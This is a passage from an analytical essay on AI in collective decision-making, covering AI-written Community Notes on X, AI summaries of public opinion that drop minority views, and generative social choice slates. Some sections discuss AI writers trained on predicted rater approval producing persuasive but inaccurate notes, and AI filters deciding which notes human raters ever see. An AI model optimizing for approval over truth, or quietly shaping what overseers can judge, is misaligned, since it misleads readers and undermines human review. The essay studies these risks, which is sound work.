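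Laprevotte also points out that a supporting rating can count against a note. Suppose a note has ten ratings and a score of 0.403, and an eleventh rater, who likes nearly everything ($i_u$ = 0.5), marks it as helpful. That rating is only 0.3 higher than the model predicts for this person, so if nothing else changes, the score falls to 0.398 and the note no longer qualifies. A panel that adopted X's rule might have to explain to a member how their approval contributed to a proposal's rejection.

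### Supernotes and its simulated jury

The bridging requirement is hard to meet. Laprevotte cites a finding by the Supernotes team that on 91% of posts with at least one proposed note, X never shows any. The team suspected that several mediocre notes often contain the material for a good one.

In Supernotes, a language model merges the existing notes on a post into many candidate notes. Another model, trained on millions of past ratings, predicts how a jury of raters with different viewpoints would rate each candidate. The Community Notes formula scores the candidates from these predicted ratings, and the one with the best score wins. This closely resembles the Habermas Machine's simulated election, but it uses bridging instead of the Schulze method.

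Recruited participants who saw a Supernote next to the best existing note on the same post preferred the Supernote about three times in four. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) rightly calls this a small-scale experiment. The participants weren't X's raters, and they judged finished texts in a survey, not in the middle of an argument. A jury built from past ratings also can't reflect anything that has changed people's minds since. Supernotes does at least start from notes that people wrote, while X's AI writers mostly start from the post.

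### Two comparisons with human notes

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker built their own AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. X supplied posts that enough users had flagged as possibly misleading. A Grok model searched for evidence, and GPT-5-mini then decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. The system wrote no note for about 36% of posts, usually because it judged that people wouldn't find them misleading. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these with the 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

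X showed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones. But the AI writer had to wait for users to flag a post, while people could write at once. On posts with both kinds of note, about two thirds of the human notes came first. The median human note collected 51 ratings and the median AI note 22. Under Laprevotte's formula, this difference alone can decide whether X shows a note. If two notes each have ratings that average 0.5 above expectation, the one with 51 ratings scores 0.43 and the one with 22 scores 0.36, so X shows only the first.

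Li and Bakker therefore compared individual ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters in the political centre rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes. Li and Bakker say that AI notes do better across the political spectrum. This is true of the averages, but they estimate the lead at about 0.10 among left-leaning raters and only 0.01 among right-leaning ones. That difference is large for a system built to reward agreement between the two sides.

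They also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes still scored higher, 0.21 to 0.18. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the pairs got equal ratings, and the AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the rest. The advantage seems real but small. Even this comparison can't correct for reading order, since someone who has just read one good note may see little point in another.

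The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers all Community Notes written between September 2025 and March 2026, including 31,464 from 24 AI accounts. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes, about twice the 8.9% it showed of the human notes.

The two studies counted different human notes, which could explain most of the contradiction between the R Street Institute's figures and Li and Bakker's raw ones. The R Street Institute counted human notes on any post. Li and Bakker counted only those on posts their AI writer had also annotated, and X showed 18.02% of these, twice the general rate for people and the same as the R Street Institute's rate for AI. The studies also covered different periods and AI writers, so the comparison only suggests this explanation. People also use about 18% of their notes to say that a post is *not* misleading, which AI writers cannot do.

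Another of the R Street Institute's measures counts only notes that received a verdict. Among these, raters found 88.8% of AI notes helpful, against 68.5% of human notes. The institute projects from this that about 7,000 neglected AI notes would yield about 6,200 more published corrections if people rated them. This assumes that neglected notes are as good as rated ones. They may well be worse, because raters can skip notes they don't find helpful, as Miller and colleagues mention.

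The two studies do agree that the AI writers' typical fault is correcting posts that need no correction. The R Street Institute gives the example of a note under a joke post that correctly identified where a meme character came from.

### Who writes the notes in late 2026

The system has changed a great deal since both evaluations. Early on, eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10% of the notes visible each day, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Mantzarlis's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (2025) reported that by mid-November 2025 a bot called Zesty Walnut Grackle had published 1,143 notes in eleven weeks and become the most prolific contributor, human or AI. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to the online publication Indicator, which wrote that power over the system was passing to "a tiny group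 of hobbyists and researchers".

In the autumn of 2026, X's engineers published a description of their own AI writer, the Community Writer, along with its code. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that the six accounts running it wrote more than 90% of all AI notes in September and 55% of all notes that raters found helpful. For months, raters had no easy way to know that X was the main author of the AI notes.

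The Community Writer first uses a model to predict which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note. Two versions of Grok, the company's language model, then research those posts and draft notes. One version, CN Grok, has had extra training on Community Notes data. Other models predict which drafts raters will dislike and reject those drafts. After submission, the system checks the ratings every minute and deletes poorly rated notes, sometimes after only three ratings.

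X now shows 86% more notes a day than it did before AI writers arrived. In June 2026, 42% of the posts with a published note had no human proposal and 30% had no AI proposal, so each kind of writer covers posts that the other misses. But the success rate of AI notes is no longer unusually high. DiResta puts it at about 9% for X's own AI accounts, counting deleted notes, which is similar to the rate for other leading bots and lower than the rate for some of the most productive human writers.

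### Learning from the raters

Li, De and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI writers learn from the community's ratings through a method they called reinforcement learning from community feedback. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, receives a score for each, and shifts toward those that score well. Here the scores would come from a simulated jury. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a draft, and the system would use these predictions to calculate the draft's expected $i_n$, which would serve as the writer's reward. Supernotes uses its jury to choose between finished drafts, whereas this method would train the writer to produce drafts that the jury rates highly. CN Grok is the closest system in operation, since X trained it on what people had previously found helpful.

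The first risk the proposal describes is that notes may persuade without being accurate. The reward measures predicted approval, so a false claim that raters can't detect receives as much reward as a true one, and more if it is more convincing. The risk grows as models get better at assembling seemingly solid evidence for almost anything.

How worrying this is depends on how closely raters' approval follows accuracy. In an encouraging older study cited by Miller and colleagues, 97% of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. But people wrote those notes, and they had not learned what raters like from millions of training examples. The link between approval and accuracy may weaken when an author optimises for approval.

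In Li and Bakker's study, the tags that raters attached to their ratings show that they preferred the AI notes for their sourcing and tone. Raters credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes (58% against 51%) and called them argumentative less often (15% against 22%), but called them incorrect about equally often (24% against 23%). The AI notes were also a third longer and, by a standard formula, more than two school years harder to read. A busy rater could easily mistake a neutral tone and a Reuters citation for accuracy.

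Some of the credit is deserved, because Li and Bakker checked the cited websites against independent ratings of news sources and found that the AI writer's were somewhat more reliable. But a reliable source can still fail to support the sentence that cites it. The 29 professional fact-checkers whom Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed worried about problems of this kind, including invented citations and fluent but misleading text. However, they have their own work to defend, and they were describing their experience with AI tools in general. Fact-checkers could test for the problem fairly easily by taking a random sample of published AI and human notes, without labels, and checking each claim against its source.

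Blandness is another danger, as it is with the Habermas Machine. Li, De and colleagues expect a naive version of their method, which rewards only agreement, to converge on an inoffensive style. They suggest also rewarding notes that are new in style or framing. That would help with the prose, but writers would still be rewarded for choosing subjects that raters agree on. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes false claims that officials were rigging the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. People and AI writers proposed corrections, but none got through the rating process. A writer that learns from such results will avoid contested elections, where false claims may do the most harm.

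### Too few ratings to go round

The proposal also anticipated that AI could produce more notes than people can rate. Ratings were already scarce. About 88% of all notes are waiting for more ratings, and DiResta writes that this share has been fairly stable for three years. Of the notes waiting in June 2026, 54% had fewer than ten ratings and so had practically no chance of publication.

Laprevotte looked at almost 530,000 waiting notes that met every main condition except the threshold for $i_n$. A third of them would have passed with more ratings of the same quality, but those ratings seldom came in. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after their first day.

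AI writers make the shortage worse when they write unnecessary notes. The R Street Institute counted 277,282 ratings that called an AI note unnecessary, and estimated that these took 6,900 hours of volunteers' time. X's response is to have AI filter notes before people see them. The Community Writer uses raters' time efficiently, since it produces 52% of published notes but receives only 22% of ratings.

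Laprevotte instead proposes changing the counting rule so that X would publish a note once the evidence from its ratings is at least as strong as the evidence behind several notes it has already published. The new note must match or beat the old ones on all eight measures, which include the support and the opposition from each political side. It would not be published if a past note with equally strong or stronger evidence was rejected. When he replayed the ratings of 857,256 notes, this rule reproduced 75.4% of X's decisions to publish and added 35,945 notes. A sample of raters judged the added notes to be about as good as those that only X's rule would have published.

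Laprevotte's rule gets more information from existing ratings and leaves the raters to judge the notes. An AI filter saves raters more time but makes some of the judgments for them. A panel with too little time to read everything would face the same choice, and should probably test how much a better rule helps before adding a filter.

### What a veto leaves to the AI

Li, De and colleagues argue that people trust Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes, not who drafts them. On this view, authority stays with the community as long as only people rate notes and every note goes through the same count. The argument is serious because the code and ratings are public, so anyone can repeat the count. The bridging rule also prevents AI writers from getting notes published by pleasing only one camp. Anyone can propose a rival note, whereas the members of a Habermas Machine group could only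 rank and criticise what the machine wrote. Biased or coordinated raters can distort the results, but they could already do so before AI writers were introduced.

Agenda power, the ability to choose which notes raters see, is the harder test for the argument. In June 2026 the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted some 40,000, of which about 3,600 were published. Its own models stopped five out of six drafts before people could rate them. It had already discarded 83% of the posts in its largest feed because it predicted that they would not end up with a helpful note. Most of these decisions were presumably sensible, and they rest on models of what raters like. But raters can only reject notes that are submitted. If the filters were slightly harder on corrections of one politician's posts, raters would see fewer of those notes and could not vote against the omission.

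Being early adds to this power. The Community Writer had the first surviving note on 60% of the posts where someone else also proposed one. Many posts have only an AI note, which Miller and colleagues take as a sign that human contributors saw it, found it helpful and felt no need to write another. Some surely did, but others may have given up competing with a program that works around the clock. Li, De and colleagues had warned that people might lose their motivation this way. X could find out by withholding its own notes for a few hours on a random sample of posts and counting how many people write notes themselves.

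There is some dispute about whether the competition is fair. According to Miller and colleagues, the Community Writer uses the same public interface as every other AI writer and has to meet the same quotas. DiResta replies that X's engineers can use Grok and search X's posts for free, while outsiders pay for both, and that few volunteers could afford tens of thousands of drafts. Both accounts can be true, since equal rules don't give equal power when one participant owns the platform. X's owner, Elon Musk, is also a frequent subject of requests for correction, or ought to be. DiResta describes how he amplified the claims about Los Angeles. Thanks to the public data, outsiders can check whether X's accounts avoid posts by particular people, and they should do so regularly. (Users can also ask Grok directly whether a post is true, and no one votes on those answers.)

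The veto is also weaker than it looks, because most unpublished notes received too few ratings rather than being rejected. On X, the post then goes without a correction. If a panel overseeing an AI system used the same rule for safety warnings, a warning that too few members had read, or that one faction disliked, would never appear. The panel would need to decide in advance what happens to items without a verdict, and for warnings the safer default is probably to publish them marked as disputed.

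Since February 2026, X has let raters suggest changes to AI-written notes instead of only vetoing them. In this feature, called Collaborative Notes, Grok writes a note and revises it in response to raters' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, examined 19,146 versions of such notes on 10,600 posts. The suggestions helped, since final versions scored significantly higher than first drafts. Yet only 1.8% of the versions reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same period. The main obstacle was again a lack of attention from raters. The median collaborative note had five raters, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings over from one version to the next. Li, De and colleagues also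 propose having AI systems argue for and against a note to help raters judge it.

The model also decides which suggestions to adopt. It adopted 38% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgment. Contributors learn what happened to their own suggestions, but the pattern only became visible in a study of more than 7,000 suggestions. The pattern is defensible for a fact-check, because a note should say what is true and not what a rater thinks is right. But a panel deciding how much risk to accept from an AI system would need those value judgments most.

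## Summaries of a thousand opinions and the minority views they lose

Raters can read the competing Community Notes on a post in a minute, but officials who consult the public have far more to read. US agencies must invite comments on most proposed regulations, and a 2017 proposal on internet rules drew 25 million. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, a dataset of 42.3 million such comments, note that at least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse them. Agencies directly adopted the wording of 26% of the comments on provisions they added to a rule. A comment left out of a summary may lose the chance to influence a rule in this way.

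### How people and a model scored the summaries

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (October 2025, revised March 2026) tests how well language models summarize large numbers of opinions. The team wrote ten questions. Five offered two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance, and five were open, such as how to improve tipping. For each question, 300 people in the US wrote an opinion, for a total of 3,000.

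Five models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B) then wrote 750 summaries of opinion sets of various sizes. The prompt asked for an overall summary, with any statistics as percentages, and did not mention minorities.

Six new participants judged each summary. They wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their perspective ("representativeness"), how informative and how neutral it was, and whether they would want policymakers to use it. They also compared it with a second summary. Because the judges had not written any of the summarized opinions, a judge whose view was missing from those opinions could fairly give even a perfect summary a low rating.

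The team used these 4,500 judgments to build DeliberationJudge, an automatic scorer based on a small language model called DeBERTa. It reads the question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts that person's four ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned from 3,600 of the judgments, and the team tested it on the other 900. A rating of $r$ out of 5 becomes $(r+1)/8$, so a 4 becomes 0.625. (The ends of the scale are for the comparisons.)

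DeliberationJudge's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.47 with people's ratings of how representative the summaries were, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. GPT-5 reached 0.37 after seeing five worked examples.

The team then had 18 models summarise between 10 and 300 opinions and scored the results with DeliberationJudge. GPT-5 Mini had the highest average, 0.622, and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B had the lowest, 0.550, or roughly 4.0 and 3.4 on the five-point scale. The exact order means little, because for the five models that people had also judged, DeliberationJudge's ranking on representativeness had a correlation of 0.60 with the human one, and a random ranking would do at least that well about one time in six.

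Scores rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. The rise is odd, because ten opinions should be easier to cover in a summary than a hundred. DeliberationJudge may have learned to give higher scores to summaries that would suit a stranger, since strangers supplied its training data.

### How large the minority gap is

To study minority views more closely, the team collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and how AI had changed people's lives. They asked all participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US, and counted those who answered "yes" as the minority and those who answered "no" or "not sure" as the rest. In a second analysis, the team defined the minority as the opinions that were outliers in the collection, regardless of whether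 their writers thought they differed from most people.

Every model represented the self-identified minority less well than everyone else.

| Minority | Opinions summarised | Gap in representativeness (0 to 1) | Rough equivalent in rating points (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-identified, tariffs | 1,000 | up to 0.08 | up to 0.6 |
| Self-identified, AI | 1,000 | about 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Outliers | 1,000 | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
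| Outliers | 300 | about 0.036 | 0.3 |

The largest gap on tariffs is slightly bigger than the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models. The team suggests that the gap was wider on tariffs because fewer people placed themselves in the minority on that question. That is plausible, but comparing two questions that also differ in format isn't enough to establish it.

Neither definition is ideal. People can be wrong about whether others agree with them, and the survey asked them to compare themselves with the whole country, while the summary covered only the sample. The outlier gap is more than noise, since randomly chosen opinions showed a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002. But part of it may be unavoidable, because an opinion unlike the others will usually be unlike any summary of them.

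The outlier gap was about the same for 300 opinions as for 1,000, and the team reported the self-identified gap only for 1,000. The study therefore gives no reason to think that the loss grows with the number of opinions, at least in this range. It also can't show whether a panel of 20 would avoid the loss.

### Can a model judge notice what is missing?

All these gaps are based on DeliberationJudge's predictions, which could make them look too small or too large. Models tend to predict middling scores when the right score is uncertain, which would make the gaps look too small. But people with unusual views probably gave many of the low ratings in the training data. If DeliberationJudge learned to give unusual opinions low scores regardless of what the summary contains, the gaps would look too large. The training data also had few examples from which to learn the difference, since a view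 held by one person in a hundred would appear in about 36 of the 3,600 training judgments, or roughly four per question.

Using an ordinary chatbot as the judge would probably be worse. Without worked examples, none of the chatbots the team tried had a correlation above 0.4 with people's judgments. The judge can also miss the same argument as the summariser, in which case the summary will still get a good score. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models and one person label the main argument in 40 public comments on a US food-assistance rule, then let all five revise their labels after seeing the models' answers. The person's revisions often introduced a way of framing the comment that none of the models had offered, though a single annotator is weak evidence.

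Models may share political leanings too. When Spangher and colleagues asked models to comment on proposed regulations, most agreed more with the government's claims than with those of labour unions. A judge with the same leaning might not notice that a summary had left out a union's objection. The models wrote comments rather than summaries, though, and nobody has yet shown this effect in a judge.

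DeliberationJudge does poorly on unfamiliar subjects, which is the most serious problem for a panel of overseers. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, its correlation with people's ratings of representativeness fell from 0.47 to 0.20. A panel would ask a new question almost every time, so it would need fresh ratings from people. The panel could also add a sentence about a missing view to a summary and check that the score rises for the people who hold that view.

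### Why rare views drop out

The most direct evidence concerns length. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) varied the number of sentences in GPT-3.5's summaries of posts about the allergy drug Claritin. One-sentence summaries were the least fair to the different groups of writers, three-sentence summaries were the fairest, and longer ones were less fair again. A 300-word summary has 30 words for each of ten opinions, but only 0.3 words for each of 1,000. Summarising in stages makes more room, but a rare view can be dropped at each stage.

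*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to see which information a model drops first when it summarizes. Researchers shorten the summary's length limit step by step and check which questions about the source can still be answered from the summary. Applied to a panel's opinions, this method would show the length at which each objection disappears.

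A second possible cause is that models treat frequency as a sign of importance. The 2025 study didn't test this, so it is a conjecture for the models in that study, but some summarising systems do it by design. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (Marozzo and Iannicelli, 2026) proposes choosing a small, balanced subset of opinions before a model summarises them. The program ranks opinions by how often they use the most common topic words, then fills a quota for each topic in proportion to its share of the whole. If 5 of 1,000 opinions raise a topic that no others raise, and the subset has 50 places, that topic's quota is 0.25, which rounds to zero. The program then excludes all five opinions, even though the subset may match the overall distribution very well.

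Models may also merge different arguments. Najera and colleagues had four models sort 1,260 comments by stance and main argument. All four identified support or opposition correctly about 93% to 96% of the time, but they found very different numbers of arguments. Mistral Medium was the most accurate on stance but found 137 arguments on average, while GPT-5.4 found 237. When the researchers made the models choose from 17 categories written by experts, the models' deepest disagreements disappeared because the categories could not represent them. The experiment shows that some models separate arguments more finely than others, but it doesn't show that merging caused the minority gap.

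Merging opposing views can even improve a summary's representativeness score. The score measures whether people recognise their own view in the text, so a vague line about "appropriate safeguards" can score well with both sides even though it hides their disagreement.

The order in which a model reads the opinions may also affect its summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* lists order bias among the systematic biases it identifies, although the paper's revised abstract no longer mentions it.

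### One warning among 200 reviews

Suppose 200 reviewers each try an AI medical assistant before a hospital adopts it. 199 find it quick and clear, if a little wordy. One reports that it recommended ten times the safe dose of a blood thinner. The AI mediator's summary reads: "Reviewers were broadly satisfied. They praised the assistant's speed and clarity and suggested shorter answers." The summary is accurate but leaves out the dosing error, and the hospital's board approves the assistant.

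The omission would barely lower the average score. If the summary scores 0.65 for each satisfied reviewer and 0.25 for the one who reported the failure, the average is 0.648. That 0.002 drop is smaller than the margin of error on any model's score in the 2025 study.

Giving each view space in proportion to its support would also lose a warning from one reviewer in 200, whose share of a 300-word summary is a word and a half. Proportional space makes sense for preferences, such as how long the answers should be. But the warning is a report of a failure, and the 199 reviewers who never saw that failure provide little evidence against it. If the failure was real and each reviewer tried the assistant once, the best estimate is one such error in every 200 uses, or 50 a day at a hospital that used the assistant 10,000 times a day. The reviewer may have misread the screen, but nobody will check unless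 the summary includes the warning.

A similar problem arises in summarizing feedback on AI scribes, programs that write up medical consultations. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) used GPT-4o to summarize a large set of short feedback notes from clinicians. The prompt told it to "Summarize recurring themes" and allowed no more than ten. The themes it returned included serious problems, such as fabricated details in patients' notes. But a failure that only one clinician had seen is not a recurring theme, so the model could have left it out and still followed its instructions.

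### Newer models and better prompts

No known study has repeated the 1,000-opinion test with the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether the gap has narrowed. The indirect evidence is mixed. In Najera and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro distinguished far more themes than the older Llama and Mistral models. This is encouraging, but GPT-5.4's count varied from 196 to 288 depending on the wording of the prompt. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), on political bias in news summaries, cites a long line of research in which summarisers underrepresented minority groups.

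*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared summaries by humans and five models, using general texts rather than opinions. Evaluators preferred the human summaries for informativeness in 70% to 75% of comparisons and for faithfulness in 68% to 74%, whatever the prompt or settings. They tended to prefer the models' summaries for coherence, which is a concern for a panel because omissions can be harder to notice in a well-written summary.

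Asking a model to be fair does very little. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) added "be fair with your output" to prompts for summarising product reviews and political tweets. On tweets, GPT-4o's score on one measure of unfairness rose slightly, from 34.3 to 35.0. Telling the model to count the opinions on each side before writing worked better, particularly for larger models also told to reason step by step. In one example, a small Llama model skipped the counting. Supplying the true counts worked best, but a panel would have to sort the opinions first.

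Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, use a formula instead of a language model to weigh opinions. Their system extracts each film critic's verdict on seven aspects, such as plot and pacing, and combines the verdicts with the formula. A language model then puts the result into words. GPT-5 could write reasonable summaries of conflicting reviews on its own, but other models were much less reliable, and the formula made them more consistent. It also lets a panel inspect how the opinions are weighed. But it might not preserve the warning about the blood thinner. The formula selects the verdict that differs least from the individual ones, and if it simply adds up the differences on a yes-or-no point, the majority wins by 199 to 1.

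A rule about what a summary must contain looks more promising for such cases. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) proposes that every synthesis include at least one minority critique, a line naming unresolved conflicts, and links from its phrases to the original comments. Minority views would get more weight if they were rare, distinctive or marked as important by participants. The design has no trial results, and a model could meet the rule by quoting a harmless complaint. Formal guarantees of representation don't solve the problem either, because they protect only groups above a certain size, and a single reviewer usually falls below that size.

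A panel may do better to bypass the summary for warnings. It could ask each reviewer separately whether they saw anything that could seriously hurt someone, and send every warning to a person in the reviewer's own words. With 200 reviewers, that person would probably have only a few reports to read.

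## Sets of statements with guaranteed representation

A panel that doesn't want its minority views lost in a summary can ask for a slate, which is a set of statements chosen to represent different parts of the group. The statements may contradict each other. When 60 of 100 overseers want to release an AI system and 40 don't, a single statement must either favor one side or be vague enough for both to accept. A slate can include a plain statement of each position, but someone has to decide how many statements each side gets.

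*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) treats choosing a slate of statements like electing a committee with a fixed number of seats, with the statements as candidates. Unlike in an ordinary election, the candidates aren't known beforehand, because any statement that someone could write is a candidate. The method therefore uses a language model to write promising statements and predict how each person would rate them. A fixed procedure from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, then fills the seats.

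### Who has a claim to a statement

If $n$ people share a slate of $k$ statements, each statement's fair share is $n/k$ people. With 100 people and five statements, that is 20 people. In 2017 Haris Aziz and colleagues used this idea to define justified representation for elections in which voters either approve or disapprove of each candidate. Applied to statements, a slate satisfies justified representation if, in every group of at least $n/k$ people who all approve of the same statement, at least one person approves of a statement on the slate.

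This test is easy to pass. Suppose 100 overseers are considering an AI assistant for hospitals. Sixty would release it, 25 would restrict it to hospitals that can monitor it, and 15 would delay it. Nobody approves a statement from another camp. A slate with one statement for release, one for restriction and three for delay passes, even though the smallest camp fills three of the five places. Only the release and restriction camps have at least 20 members, and each already has a statement it approves. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) similarly warn in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* that two very popular opinions may be enough for a slate of seven to pass, which leaves the other five places unconstrained.

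Fish and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test, balanced justified representation, which also works with ratings. Let $u_i(s)$ be person $i$'s rating of how well statement $s$ captures their view. To pass, there must be a way to match every person $i$ to one statement on the slate, $\omega(i)$, that meets two conditions. Each statement gets $n/k$ people, rounded up or down. And there is no group $S$, alternative statement $t$ and rating level $\theta$ for which

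$$|S| \ge \frac{n}{k}, \qquad u_i(t) \ge \theta \ \text{ and } \ u_i(\omega(i)) < \theta \ \text{ for every } i \in S$$

In words, if a group is big enough to deserve a statement, there can be no statement that all its members rate at or above some level while they all rate their assigned statements below it. The lopsided slate fails this test because only 20 of the 60 people in the release camp can be assigned the release statement, and the other 40 would all rate it above the one they were assigned.

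The guarantee is limited because a group has a valid complaint only if every member is worse off. If one person in a group of exactly 20 is satisfied, the group has no claim, even if the other 19 like none of the statements. The 15 people who want a delay are too few to have a claim of their own. The slate would need seven statements for them to have one, and 100 for a lone overseer with a safety warning to have one.

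Within those limits, the test favours specific statements over bland ones. Fish and colleagues give an example with two people and a slate of two statements. Each person has a statement that they rate 3 and the other rates 0, and both people rate two vaguer statements 2. Some older tests add up each person's ratings across the slate, so the vague pair scores higher, with 4 points per person instead of 3. Balanced justified representation matches each person to one statement, so it requires the specific pair.

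### Building the slate in rounds

For 100 people and five statements, the procedure works as follows.

1. The model looks for the statement with the highest 20th-best rating among the people who remain. This is the rating from the 20th person if they line up from most to least enthusiastic.
2. The program adds that statement to the slate.
3. The model predicts how each remaining person would rate it, and the program matches the 20 with the highest ratings to it.
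4. The program sets those 20 people aside and starts again with the rest, until it has five statements.

Now suppose the hospital overseers use a scale from 0 to 6, and the release camp has three lines of argument with 20 supporters each.

| Round | Statement added | People matched to it | Lowest rating among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Release it to shorten waiting times | 20 for release | 6 |
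| 2 | Release it and publish every error | 20 for release | 6 |
| 3 | Release it and let hospitals opt out | 20 for release | 6 |
| 4 | Restrict it to hospitals that can monitor it | 20 for restriction | 6 |
| 5 | Restrict it to a small trial, then decide | 5 for restriction, 15 for delay | 4 |

In the last round, a statement simply calling for delay would get a rating of 6 from 15 people but perhaps 1 from the other five, so its 20th-best rating would be 1. The compromise wins because everyone rates it 4. If those five had also wanted a delay, the camp would have been large enough to get its own statement.

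This procedure always passes the stricter test. If any 20 people would all rate some statement at level $\theta$ or above, they all remain in the pool until the program matches the first of them. Until then, their statement is available and has a 20th-best rating of at least $\theta$. The program therefore picks a statement whose 20th-best rating is at least as high and gives it to the 20 people who rate it highest. The first member of the original group to be matched is among those recipients, so that person gets a statement they rate at $\theta$ or above, which is enough to pass the test.

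In practice, Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4o, the 2024 model they used, was good at writing a statement for a given set of people but bad at working out which people could agree. They therefore used a clustering program to group people. GPT-4o scored every participant on 50 points taken from their answers, the program grouped people with similar scores, and GPT-4o wrote a statement for each group. In each round, they selected the statement with the best predicted ratings.

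### When the model's answers are wrong

The proof assumes that the model finds the best of all possible statements and predicts every rating correctly, and no model does either. In general, the model also has to read a large part of the group at once. If it can read only 16 of the 100 people at a time, no procedure can guarantee a result that passes even the weaker test, however many times it queries the model. To prove this, Fish and colleagues imagine one statement that all 100 people like and, for every possible set of 16 people, a statement that only those 16 like. The model may answer every query with one of these narrower statements. Five of them satisfy at most 80 people, which leaves at least 20 who are entitled to the statement that everyone likes.

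Real opinions are unlikely to be so perverse. Fish and colleagues also prove that if statements are limited in how freely they can divide people, the model can read only a random sample of participants' opinions in each round and the slate will still pass with high probability. The sample doesn't have to grow with the number of participants, which in principle makes a national consultation possible. But it grows with at least the fourth power of the number of statements, so a slate twice as long needs a sample at least 16 times as large.

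Wrong answers weaken the guarantee by an amount that a sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), works out exactly. Its revised procedure allows for four kinds of error:

- Predicted ratings may be off by up to $\beta$ levels.
- People may like a generated statement up to $\delta$ levels less than they should.
- A generated statement may win only a fraction $\gamma$ of the supporters that the best one would.
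- The model may misjudge length, and so search only among statements up to a fraction $\mu$ of the length it is allowed.

If all statements are treated as equally long, the length error is zero. The guarantee then protects only groups of at least $\frac{1}{\gamma} \cdot \frac{n}{k}$ people whose own statements fall more than $2\beta + \delta$ levels below $\theta$. The prediction error $\beta$ counts twice because the model can both underrate a better statement and overrate the one it picks.

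With $\beta = 1$, $\delta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.8$, the group must have 25 members and the gap must exceed three levels. The guarantee still rules out a slate on which 25 people would all give some other statement a 6 and all rate their own below 3. It does not rule out a slate on which only 24 people would do so, or on which 25 would give the other statement a 6 but rate their own at exactly 3. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure can improve on $2\beta + \delta$, although in simulations with random errors their slates did much better than this worst case.

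These formulas depend on the largest prediction error for any person, not the average error. In tests on statements whose ratings it hadn't been given, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 levels on the seven-level scale, so some were off by more. People whose ratings a model regularly predicts badly could lose their claim to a statement even if its average accuracy looks good.

Fish and colleagues propose a safeguard called "trust, but verify". Participants submit their own statements and vote on them alongside the slate, and the group adopts the slate only if none of those statements exposes a violation of the representation guarantee. This check is the most valuable part of the design for a panel of overseers because it uses real votes instead of predictions. It can catch a violation only if someone submits the missing statement, but people who feel ignored are the most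 likely to write one.

### Trials on abortion policy, drug reviews and city planning

In August 2024 Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents for their views on abortion policy. The participants answered open questions, summed up their position in three sentences and rated five example statements from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally") for how well each captured their view. The resulting slate of five statements had three that were clearly pro-choice and one that was pro-life. The fifth combined discomfort with abortion with support for it being legal in cases of special hardship.

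The team then showed the slate to 100 new people and matched 20 of them to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one said it did less than "well".

A much simpler method came close. When GPT-4o wrote five statements from a single prompt containing everyone's answers, 78 people gave their statement one of the top two ratings, and three rated it below "well". The team also looked for the kind of group the stricter test counts, whose members all rated the same statement from the rival slate at or above a certain level and their own below that level. The largest such group had five members for the full method and nine for the simple prompt, both well short of the 20 needed for a violation. The full method seems better, but one trial with a gap this small can't show that the guarantee made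 the difference. Models' training data also covers abortion far more than whatever new AI system a panel has to judge, so a careful procedure might matter more for judging such a system.

Boehmer and colleagues added a word limit for the whole slate, which the program can divide among any number of statements. Fairness then also depends on how long each statement is. If nine people hold one view and a tenth holds the opposite, two statements of equal length give a misleading picture, so their version of the test reserves nine tenths of the words for the majority. They tried the system on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments from 41 people about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, with about 160 words per slate.

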